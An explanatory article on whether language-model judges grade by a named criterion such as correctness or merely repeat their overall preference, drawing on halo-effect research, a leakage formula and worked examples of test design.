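# Do judge models grade by the criterion they are given? Comparing overall and single-criterion verdicts

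## What does it mean for a judge model to follow a criterion?

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. It receives a prompt containing a user's question, one or more answers and a grading instruction, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. The instruction can specify an overall verdict on each answer as a whole or a criterion verdict on a single named quality, such as correctness, helpfulness or conciseness. A rubric is a written set of criteria, sometimes with weights or score levels.

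*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for judge models' verdicts. The first is measuring models, as in the well-known benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes both benchmarks as holistic because they ask for one judgment of the whole answer. The second use is labeling data. The third is training, where developers either use the verdict directly as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase, or use verdicts to fit a reward model, a separate model that supplies that number. In a benchmark, verdicts based on the wrong quality misrank some models. In training they do more harm, since a "correctness" reward that actually favors friendliness will make the model friendlier rather than more accurate.

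Suppose a cook staying at 3,000 metres asks a chatbot why the pasta is still hard after the time on the packet. One answer is friendly and thorough. It explains that water boils at a lower temperature because air pressure falls with height, recommends boiling the pasta longer and tasting it along the way, and suggests a pressure cooker for beans. But it gives the boiling point at that height as 80°C, when the true figure is about 90°C. The other answer is curt but accurate: "Water boils at about 90°C up there. Cook it longer."

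A judge model can score these two answers separately, say from 1 to 10, or compare them and pick the better one. Separate scores allow comparison across thousands of answers, but these two might both get an 8, which would hide the difference between them. A direct comparison reveals small differences, but not how large they are or whether either answer is good.

When comparing two answers, judge models can also favour one because of its place in the prompt, a position preference that Chehbouni and colleagues trace through many studies. The usual check is to run the prompt twice, with the friendly answer first and then with the curt answer first. If the judge picks the friendly answer both times, the verdict depends on the answers rather than their order. If it picks whichever comes first, the verdict carries no information about either answer. Shuffling the order at random, as *Decision Models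 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does, takes fewer runs. Over many pairs, this stops the preference from helping one side, though any single verdict may still be due to placement. Checking for position preference matters here because a judge that always picks the first answer will return the same verdict on overall quality and on correctness while the order stays fixed, so it will appear to be ignoring the criterion.

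### "Better" and "more correct"

Most cooks would probably get more from the friendly answer, because its advice is sound and its wrong number doesn't affect what they should do with the pasta. A stricter grader might hold that any factual error disqualifies an answer, and choose the curt one. Both choices are defensible, because a grader asked which answer is "better" has to decide how to weigh their qualities.

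"More correct" leaves much less room for interpretation, because tone, length and the tip about beans no longer count. The friendly answer contains a false statement and the curt one doesn't, so the curt answer is more correct. A judge that prefers the friendly answer overall should therefore reverse its verdict when asked to judge correctness. Two answers form a conflict pair when one is better on one criterion and the other is better on another criterion or overall.

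Suppose the judge sticks with the friendly answer anyway. There are at least three ways to arrive at that verdict.

The judge may have misunderstood the criterion. "More correct" could mean "contains more true statements", and on that count the friendly answer wins easily. This reading is reasonable, and the prompt doesn't exclude it. Researchers also interpret the same criterion in different ways. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how different papers asked for "fluency" on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. The original instructions to human annotators concerned the quality of individual sentences. One later paper gave its judge model a definition that also covered spelling, punctuation and word choice, while another simply asked which summary was more fluent. A judge that followed each prompt could give different verdicts on the same summaries.

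Or the judge may have failed to detect the difference. If it can't estimate the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres, it has no basis for choosing between 80°C and 90°C.

The remaining possibility is that the judge fails to keep other qualities out of its verdict. In that case, it interprets "correct" as intended and would identify 80°C as an error if asked about that sentence alone, but it still picks the friendly answer because that answer is warm and thorough.

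Only this last case is plainly a failure to follow the instruction. A judge that misreads an ambiguous word may only need a better prompt. If the judge lacks a fact, a perfectly obedient human grader who lacked the same fact would do no better. All three cases produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred.

They can also overlap. A judge that can't check the number may treat the careful, thorough tone as a sign of reliability. It isn't clear that this is disobedience, because the judge may be making a decent guess if thorough answers do tend to be accurate. Psychologists had the same difficulty with human raters long before judge models existed.

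### The halo effect in human ratings

*A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (Wells, 1907) contains one of the earliest observations on this question. Twenty graders, mostly graduate students of English at Columbia, ranked ten American authors for general merit and then for ten qualities, including charm, clearness and imagination. Wells noticed that the graders tended to keep grading general merit when they were supposed to be grading the qualities, and expected this to be worst where a quality was ill-defined. The result might be a "grading of Charm by general merit instead of general merit by Charm". Wells doubted that this had done much damage, and the rankings of Edgar Allan Poe support that doubt. The graders put him second in general merit and last in wholesomeness, with little disagreement. People can evidently separate a criterion from their overall opinion when the criterion is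 distinct enough.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he examined officers' ratings of their subordinates and found that the ratings of supposedly separate qualities were far too closely related. The handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of the figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and, suspiciously, 0.51 with those for physique. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step; 0 means no such relation.) Thorndike explained that a rater forms an impression of the person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this impression colours each separate rating. In a judge model, the halo effect means that a general impression of an answer pulls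 the ratings of its separate qualities towards it.

Correlated ratings alone don't prove it, however. Perhaps the fitter cadets really were somewhat better leaders. The psychologist William Cooper's 1981 review of the subject kept the two sources apart, and Tallarigo, in *Rating Delay* (1988), sets out the arithmetic. True halo is the real correlation among the qualities. Halo error is what remains after subtracting it:

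halo error = observed correlation − true correlation

If friendliness and correctness correlate at 0.3 across a set of answers, and a judge's scores for them correlate at 0.5, the halo error is 0.2. The error is negative when a rater's scores correlate less than the qualities themselves do. The true correlation is hard to find. In one of Cooper's studies, experts had established reference scores for videotaped job performances. The correlations among the raters' scores resembled those among the experts' scores (0.89) more than they resembled people's beliefs about which qualities belong together (0.55), so much of the apparent halo was probably real. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), thought the confusion of true and illusory halo was bad enough to propose a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

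An experiment can avoid this problem by holding the quality fixed and changing only the general impression. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was warm and respectful of students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students saw one version. Most who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found his looks irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the warm group and very few of the cold group. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both films, so the difference came from what he said and how he said it. When asked whether their liking for him had affected their other ratings, most students denied it. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that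 his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak form of halo from a strong one, much as we distinguished the pasta answers above. In the weak form, a general impression fills in for information the rater lacks, as when a judge that has not learned the boiling point favors the friendlier text. In the strong form, the impression changes a rating even though the rater had all the information needed. Only the strong form shows that a judge could have applied the criterion but based its verdict on something else.

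Some criteria leave more room for halo than others. Michela (2022), in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students’ evaluation of teaching*, cites Cooper's view that concrete, descriptive items should show the least halo, which fits what Wells suspected about charm. But even concrete items can show some. Michela also describes a survey that asked students how likely it was that their instructor owned a pet tiger, or shed tears with magical healing powers. A composite of the answers to such questions correlated at 0.23 with the instructor's overall rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that none of the judge models it tested showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two human raters on the same essays and traits.

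### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Schools have long marked essays in two ways. Holistic marking gives one mark for the whole essay. Analytic marking gives separate marks for aspects such as grammar, organisation and content, so that a student can see what to work on. Analytic marking is worth the extra work only if one mark can change without the others, because six marks that always rise and fall together give the student no more information than one.

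Judge models tend to match human markers better when they give one overall mark than when they score separate traits. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on essays with a single overall mark, 0.41 on a set with three traits and 0.32 on a set with six. The sets contained different essays by different kinds of student, so the marking scheme alone can't explain the gap. Still, the model's good result on overall marks clearly didn't carry over to separate traits.

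Developers often vouch for a judge model by reporting how well it agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this establishes convergent validity, meaning that the scores go along with another measure of the same thing. Following a criterion also requires discriminant validity, meaning that the score for correctness must not be a score for something else. If the answer people prefer overall is also the more correct one in 85 of 100 pairs, a judge that ignores the word "correct" and always picks the preferred answer will match the correctness labels on a respectable 85 pairs. It will also get all 15 conflict pairs wrong, where the preferred answer is not the more correct one. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the human labels record only overall preference, because even perfect agreement would not show how the judge treats a named criterion.

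Something similar happens with real essays. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 essays, most of them by learners of English, which trained raters had marked overall and on ten aspects. They calculated reference scores from the marks of the twelve most consistent raters, then had three language models mark the same essays. When they asked GPT-4.1 to score the complexity of the language, its scores correlated with the human complexity scores at 0.848. When they asked only for an overall mark, the correlation with those same complexity scores was 0.927. For the writer's willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.340 when they asked for that aspect and 0.910 when they asked for an overall mark. The pattern wasn't universal (Llama 3.1 70B did better on complexity when the prompt named it, 0.814 against 0.758), and these models are now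 old. But anyone who saw only the 0.927 would conclude that GPT-4.1 was applying the complexity criterion very well, even though its prompt hadn't mentioned complexity.

The human scores explain this. Overall marks and complexity marks correlated at 0.993, so a judge that ranked the essays well in general would almost certainly rank them well on complexity too. Some of that correlation is surely real, since better writers tend to write more complex sentences. Some of it may be halo, because the raters gave their overall mark before marking the aspects. If so, a judge model that reproduces the raters' error agrees with them more. Human appraisal has the same problem. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed with one another but their ratings still showed halo.

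Bannò and colleagues therefore tried a stricter comparison. They put all the aspects on a common scale, subtracted each essay's own average, and checked whether a marker could pick out the aspects that were unusually weak or strong for that essay. A marker can't do this by judging general quality alone. GPT-4.1 scored 49 out of 100 at finding essays with unusually weak complexity, on a measure that rewards precision, compared with 31 for a single human rater and about 12 for random guessing. So its complexity scores did reflect complexity in particular, even though they had matched the human ranking less well than its overall marks had. It scored only 16 on willingness to communicate, barely better than guessing, while the single human rater scored 33.

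## How is the overall-versus-criterion test run, and what can it show?

The overall-versus-criterion test shows a judge model the same two answers under two prompts, one about overall quality and one about a single criterion, and compares the verdicts. Because the answers stay the same, a consistent change in the verdict must come from the change in the question. An inconsistent change may not, because judge models also change their verdicts when the prompt stays the same.

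### Running the test

The researcher first fixes a set of answer pairs, then writes prompts that differ only in the question. For the pasta answers, they could read:

> Here are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is better overall? Reply with one letter, A or B.

> Here are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is more correct, meaning that it contains fewer false statements? Reply with one letter, A or B.

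Under the definition in the second prompt, a longer answer does not win by containing more true statements. Any other difference between the prompts could also explain a changed verdict. For instance, if only the correctness prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judge might do better on correctness because it reasoned for longer. The *preference tasks* from Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, come close to this design. They are grading templates that use the same opening instructions for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following and an overall rating.

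Adding "ignore tone and length" to the correctness prompt would test whether a judge can set tone and length aside when told to. A judge could pass that test and still be swayed by them when the prompt only names the criterion.

Each question goes to the judge in a separate call, so that the judge doesn't see its overall verdict when deciding on correctness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* similarly uses one criterion per call as its main mode, to avoid halo effects. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to warmth, with a separate call for each attribute and each order of the answers. That took 182.7 million calls, not counting the overall verdicts. Their prompts asked which answer had *more* of an attribute. More correctness is better, but more verbosity often isn't, so anyone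 comparing such verdicts with overall ones has to decide beforehand which direction counts as good.

The researcher runs every prompt with the answers in both orders and matches each letter verdict to the answer it stood for before comparing verdicts. Cao and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the two orders produced different winners. Two small models chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. The other 19 gave the same definite verdict in both orders on only 27% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because two answers about pasta may not differ in humour. Still, a researcher who drops unstable verdicts should report how many, and should treat the overall and single-criterion prompts the same way. Cao and colleagues warn that they collected their overall verdicts in one order only and never repeated them, so noise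 affected the two kinds of verdict differently.

Each prompt also needs several identical runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off response caching for their repeated runs, because a cache can return the stored first answer and make any judge look perfectly stable. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the program failed to extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from its free-text replies, so the main study restricted replies to a few permitted values. With 200 pairs, two prompts, two orders and five runs, the test takes 4,000 calls.

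A judge could instead score each answer separately under each prompt, but many pairs would then tie and give no verdict. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared such scores with GPT-4's preferences. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as successes raised the figure to 92.6%, so about 42% of the pairs were ties.

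Finally, people label which answer in each pair is better on the criterion. Without these labels, the researcher can see that a verdict changed, but not whether it should have. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that every question about the judge itself requires trusted labels or varied phrasings, because a reliability coefficient partly reflects the set of answers the judge scored. Preferably, the labellers should not have just given an overall verdict on the same pair, or their own halo effect may bias the labels. Labelling is expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts, on 650 questions with six answers each, would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. It also found human annotators so inconsistent that it warns against treating their labels as an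 absolute gold standard.

### What each outcome supports

Suppose people have labelled the curt pasta answer as the more correct one. The judge can then produce four combinations of verdicts.

If the judge picks the curt answer under both prompts, its correctness verdict is right but doesn't show that it graded by correctness, because a judge that repeated its overall verdict would also get this pair right. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, similarly notes that halo in human raters can even make a specific rating more valid, provided the general impression is a good guide to the specific quality.

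If the judge picks the friendly answer overall and the curt one for correctness, that suggests it is following the criterion. A single pair isn't strong evidence, since a judge answering at random would produce the same combination a quarter of the time. The judge might also be using a shortcut, such as preferring the shorter answer whenever a prompt mentions correctness. To rule this out, the set should include pairs in which the longer answer is more correct.

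If the judge picks the friendly answer both times, its correctness verdict is wrong and matches its overall verdict. A halo effect could explain this, but so could a lack of skill. The researcher can test the judge's knowledge by asking it separately whether water boils at 80°C at 3,000 metres. A judge that rejects the figure has the necessary knowledge, but it may still have failed to check the figure while comparing the two answers.

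In the last combination, the judge picks the curt answer overall and the friendly one for correctness. A halo effect can't easily explain this error, because the correctness verdict goes against the judge's overall preference. Misreading and noise are more likely explanations, and repeated runs help to tell them apart. A judge that takes "more correct" to mean "contains more true statements" should choose the friendly answer for correctness in nearly every run, whereas noise should make the verdicts vary.

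When the judge compares two answers and ties aren't allowed, a correctness verdict that matches its overall pick is right if that pick is the more correct answer and wrong otherwise. A verdict that differs from the overall pick can therefore be right only when that pick is the less correct answer, so only those pairs can show the judge correctly overriding its overall preference.

### A simple model of leakage

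A short formula makes this more exact:

criterion verdict = sign((1 − k)d + kg + noise)

Here *d* is the true difference between the answers on the criterion, positive when answer A is better. The judge's general preference is *g*, positive when the judge favours A. The leakage *k* is the share of the verdict that comes from the general preference, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The judge picks A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative.

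If the curt pasta answer is A, with *d* = 2 and *g* = −3, the curt answer is better on correctness, but the judge's overall preference for the friendly answer is larger than that lead. Without noise, the sum is 2(1 − *k*) − 3*k*, or 2 − 5*k*, so the judge picks the curt answer if *k* is below 0.4 and the friendly one if it is above. If the judge instead prefers the curt answer overall, with *g* = 3, the sum becomes 2 + *k*. This is positive for every possible *k*, so the judge gets the pair right whether it applies the criterion perfectly or ignores it.

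In general, when *d* and *g* have opposite signs, the verdict changes at k = |d| / (|d| + |g|), where the bars denote absolute value. Another conflict pair, with *d* = 3 and *g* = −1, has its threshold at 0.75. A judge that gets this pair right and the pasta pair wrong must have a *k* between 0.4 and 0.75. More conflict pairs with other thresholds would narrow the range, but pairs with matching signs would not.

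With noise, a judge will occasionally make errors on pairs with matching signs, but less often when *k* is large, because 2 + k is then further from zero. To estimate *k* from those errors, a researcher would need to know the sizes of *d* and *g* across many pairs. Human labels usually give only the direction, which isn't enough to tell high leakage from low noise on such pairs. In practice, the estimate of *k* therefore depends on the conflict pairs. It also depends on the scales for *d* and *g*, so a *k* of 0.4 for correctness needn't mean the same as a *k* of 0.4 for conciseness.

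A small position preference can change the verdict on the pairs closest to their threshold, so a researcher who drops every pair with an unstable verdict may discard some of the best evidence about *k*.

Lack of skill lowers a judge's effective *d*, because a judge can only use a difference that it detects. If it misses the wrong boiling point, its effective *d* is zero, leaving only *kg* plus noise. If the noise is small enough, even a leakage of 0.05 then makes the judge choose the friendly answer. This is the weak form of halo that Nisbett and Wilson described, and the output looks just like that of a judge with very high leakage. The same problem arises with human raters. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared explanations based on a general impression, on one conspicuous quality, and on a failure to tell the qualities apart.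 They found the general-impression account the most defensible, but judge models may differ, and *g* could be mostly a preference for length.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a related model to the probabilities that judges assign to their verdicts:

log-odds of picking A = aq + b + δ + κ + residual

In this equation, *q* is a panel of judges' shared preference for answer A in a given pair, *a* is how strongly one judge responds to it, and *b* is that judge's constant bias towards A. δ is the effect of a changed condition, such as swapped order or a stricter rubric, on the whole panel, and κ is its effect on the individual judge. In this model, a changed condition shifts the log-odds of every pair by the same amount, which is a limitation here. Switching from "better" to "more correct" should push some pairs towards A and others towards B, so a model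 of criterion following needs a term like *d* that varies from pair to pair. Ba and colleagues also count sensitivity to a changed condition as a warning sign. That may be sensible for a stricter rubric, but the verdict should change when the criterion changes on a conflict pair.

### A worked example

In an invented test with 200 pairs of answers, the judge's overall pick is the more correct answer in 140 pairs and the less correct answer in the other 60. Its correctness verdicts are as follows.

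| | Correctness verdict right | Correctness verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pick is the more correct answer (140 pairs) | 133, same as overall | 7, different from overall |
| Overall pick is the less correct answer (60 pairs) | 24, different from overall | 36, same as overall |

The judge is right on 157 of the 200 pairs (78.5%), an accuracy many developers would accept. The two prompts agree on 133 + 36 = 169 pairs (84.5%). But on the 60 conflict pairs, where following the criterion means choosing against the overall pick, the judge does so only 24 times (40%).

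A judge that was 95% right on both groups would give 133 correct verdicts in the larger group and 57 in the smaller one. Its verdicts under the two prompts would match on those 133 pairs and on the 3 it got wrong in the smaller group, for a total of 136 pairs, or 68%. A perfect judge of correctness would show 70% agreement, because the overall pick is the more correct answer in 70% of pairs. So neither high nor low agreement is good in itself.

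A researcher who has only the headline figures can still recover the 40%. The same-and-right pairs count towards both accuracy and agreement, so they cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. What remains gives:

success on conflict pairs = ½ + (accuracy − agreement) / (2 × share of conflict pairs)

Here the judge's accuracy on the conflict pairs is 0.5 + (0.785 − 0.845) / 0.6 = 0.4. Any judge that agrees with its own overall verdicts more often than it is right must get more than half of the conflict pairs wrong.

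The judge does follow the criterion to some extent. It departs from its overall pick on 40% of the pairs where it should and on only 5% of the pairs where it shouldn't, a gap that random switching would not produce. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, explain why both rates are needed in a similar test, where the criterion stays fixed and the answers change. They measure how often a verdict stays the same when it should and how often it changes when it should, and prove that neither rate limits the other. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one that always changes it scores the reverse, so any symmetric average rates these two useless judges equally. Chen and colleagues therefore never report the second rate without the first, and they call a judge uninterpretable if its first rate is too low.

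Sixty conflict pairs is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval around the 40% runs from about 29% to 53%, so this invented test couldn't rule out that the judge does slightly better than chance on those pairs. Adding a thousand pairs where the overall pick is already the more correct answer would hardly help.

### Repeat agreement limits what to expect

Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt runs again. It varies widely between judges, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most probable output. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical input and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user prompts, the flip rate was 4.9% across all items but about 40% on items where the verdict flipped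 at least once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of about 14% for two judges across 29 questions, with one judge reaching 56% on a reasoning question. Agreement is lower when randomness is added deliberately. Girrbach and colleagues scored the same answers ten times at temperature 0.7, and even the most consistent of their 12 judges gave its most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time.

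In the worked example, the two prompts disagreed on 31 of the 200 pairs, or 15.5%. If the judge changes 14% of its verdicts on an identical rerun, that is barely more than noise alone would produce. The concentration of disagreements in the conflict group is more informative. Noise spread evenly over the pairs would put about 9 of the 31 disagreements in that group, but 24 are there. Conflict pairs may be closer calls and so noisier, so the researcher should measure repeat agreement separately in each group.

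Noise also limits how high agreement and accuracy can be. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs, independently each time. Two runs then match if both give the usual verdict or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Two prompts with the same meaning would therefore agree at most 90.5% of the time. Even if the judge's usual verdict always followed the criterion, a single run would be right on only 95% of conflict pairs, so the 40% should be compared with 95% rather than 100%.

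Taking the majority of five runs raises the ceiling on agreement. If a judge departs from its usual verdict on a pair 20% of the time, the majority departs from it only about 6% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't correct a usual verdict that is wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more stable but didn't make them as accurate as a second trained human's. A judge can also give consistent verdicts and still favor one position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability above 0.95, although one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons and 62% of Gemini's.

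### Correcting for chance

Two judges that flip coins agree on half of all pairs, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa adjusts raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often each side gives each verdict. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench and found that each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. Norman and colleagues also left human ties out of the raw figure.

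Kappa is useful here, but it doesn't solve the main difficulty. If the judge in the worked example picks A and B equally often under both prompts, its 84.5% agreement between prompts becomes a kappa of 0.69. The better judge, with 68% agreement, gets 0.36. Anyone who treats agreement between prompts as a virtue would therefore still rank the worse judge higher.

Kappa compares the judge's accuracy with that of a coin flip, but the right baseline is a judge that ignores the criterion and repeats its overall verdict. That judge would be right on 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%. Replacing chance agreement with 70% gives (0.785 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.28, so naming correctness in the prompt produced 28% of the possible improvement over this baseline. For the judge that was 95% right on both groups, the figure is 0.83.

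### Unstated weights

An overall prompt leaves the judge to decide how much each quality counts. So does a rubric, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, names criteria but not their relative importance. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the same gap in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of model answers with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A popular version of the dataset reduces these scores to one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, which requires deciding which qualities matter more whenever they conflict.

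A judge that weights correctness above everything else will give nearly the same verdicts under the overall and correctness prompts, even when it follows both. It will also have few conflict pairs, which makes it hard to test. A judge that favors friendly answers might have 60 conflict pairs out of 200 and a stricter one only 15, so their success rates would come from different pairs. A regression of overall verdicts on criterion scores can estimate the weights each judge uses in practice, but it doesn't make the two sets of pairs comparable.

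One remedy is to define conflict by human labels, using pairs where people prefer one answer overall but rate the other higher on the criterion. Every judge then gets the same pairs. The Omni-Reward benchmark splits real data in a comparable way. But a judge's overall verdict may differ from the human one. If the judge picks the curt pasta answer overall, the pair doesn't test whether it follows the criterion. Reporting the judge's overall verdicts on the same pairs shows how often this happens.

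### Harder pairs and wrong labels

Splitting pairs by the judge's own overall pick also makes one group harder than the other. Judges usually give correctness some weight in their overall verdicts, so the pairs where the judge prefers the less correct response overall will include many where it missed the error. A judge may fail these pairs even without any leakage.

Suppose the judge can identify the more correct answer in 160 of the 200 pairs but not in the other 40. In those 40, its overall pick is the more correct answer half the time, so 20 fall in the group of 140 and 20 in the group of 60. They make up a seventh of the first group and a third of the second. If the judge follows the criterion perfectly wherever it can and repeats its overall pick where it can't, it gets all 140 right in the first group but only 40 of the 60 in the second, or 67%. If it guessed at random where it can't,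 it would average 83% in the second group. The observed 40% is lower than either figure, but a researcher who had expected 95% would overestimate the leakage.

Errors in the human labels have a similar effect, because a wrong label also puts the pair in the wrong group. For example, suppose a judge is always right about correctness, but the labels are wrong on 10% of pairs in each group. Then 14 of the 140 pairs where its overall pick really is the more correct answer look like conflict pairs, and 6 of the 60 real conflict pairs look like pairs without a conflict. The judge agrees with the labels on 126 of the 132 pairs without an apparent conflict, or 95%, and on 54 of the 68 with one, or 79%. The label errors alone produce this gap, which looks like leakage.

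*LLM Judges as Raters* had to account for regression to the mean in essay marking. Judges appeared to overrate the weakest essays by 62 points on a 1,000-point scale and to underrate the strongest by 216. But the human marks used to sort the essays into weak and strong also contained errors, which could have produced this pattern even if the judges were unbiased. For essays with two human raters, the paper used one rater's marks to sort the essays and the other's to compare with the judges' marks. The pattern clearly remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

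The same method works here, using one person's labels to identify the conflicting pairs and another person's labels to check the verdicts. If each person is wrong on 10% of pairs, and their errors are independent, the perfect judge scores 90% in both groups and the false gap disappears. The errors may not be independent, since a persuasive wrong answer can fool both people. Labels are less doubtful when a researcher has planted a known error in one answer, but such pairs may be easier than those a judge grades in practice.

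### Errors in the records

Sometimes the judge grades correctly but a program records its verdict incorrectly. In 2023, Argilla's staff were browsing UltraFeedback's highest-rated answers when they noticed that many with an overall score of 10, the maximum, had highly negative critiques. The team's bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), traced the mismatch to answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, which appeared in the data as 10, 8 or 7.5. Argilla identified about 2,000 problem examples. In the meantime, it used the separate criterion ratings to train its own model, Notus, and reported that avoiding the overall score gave a better model.

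When an overall score of 1 is wrongly recorded as a 10, the judge appears to condemn an answer in writing and then give it full marks, which looks like a gross failure to follow instructions. In an overall-versus-criterion test, the same error could also make the judge look better than it is. If the bad answer's low correctness score is intact, the judge appears to have favoured the answer overall but rejected it on correctness, and the test counts that as evidence that the judge followed the criterion. Argilla found the error by sorting the answers by score and reading the critiques next to the numbers. Anyone running the test can check the conflict pairs the same way, including those where the judge appears to have succeeded.

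## Does naming a criterion change the scores?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from scores rather than paired verdicts. Researchers ask a judge to score the same texts for fluency and then for relevance, and check whether the two sets of scores differ where they should. If the scores barely differ, the judge may be ignoring the criterion, or the more fluent texts may also be more relevant.

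Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5 seemed to confuse criteria when it scored SummEval's summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one, as happened with fluency and relevance. Its four sets of scores also correlated with one another more closely than the experts' did, and its explanations for one criterion included remarks about others. GPT-4 agreed with the experts better (an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5) but seemed to confuse the criteria even more.

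SummEval is a poor dataset for testing this, though, because nearly all its summaries are fluent. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four newer judges score a sample of the summaries, then calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible scores. For fluency, it covered nearly all five, so the judges' fluency scores were almost useless for predicting the human ones. If such scores matched relevance better, that wouldn't mean much.

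Random error could also explain why the judge's scores correlate with one another more than the experts' do, because it weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. Suppose fluency and relevance truly correlate at 0.6. If the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.7, random error lowers their observed correlation to 0.42. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 samples for each of GPT-3.5's scores, which removes much of the random error. If those averages have a reliability of 0.95, their observed correlation would be 0.57. GPT-3.5 would then appear to separate the two qualities less well than the experts, even if it separated them equally well.

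A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human panel it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with both panels that rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable.

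### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues avoided these problems by taking 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, and damaging each in 18 ways. They intended each kind of damage to lower one quality, and any broader quality that includes it, without affecting the others.

To decide which scores should fall, they read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common criteria in a tree with overall quality at the top. Grammaticality is part of fluency, which is part of readability. Spelling mistakes should therefore lower all three scores and the overall score, but not the scores for coherence or informativeness. Forty annotators judged a sample of the damaged texts, and their judgments matched 94.4% of these expectations when they had the most detailed definitions.

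GPT-3.5 was told to judge a text's grammaticality "regardless of its content and meaning", but its scores fell by an average of 2.78 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, when a text contradicted its source. One of the texts summarises a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung tablet would be cheaper. In one damaged version, which is false but perfectly grammatical, Brian calls Apple the best brand and Josh is to avoid Samsung at all costs.

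The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average for four kinds of damage.

| Damage | Intended target | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Contradicted facts | Non-contradiction | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Reordered sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
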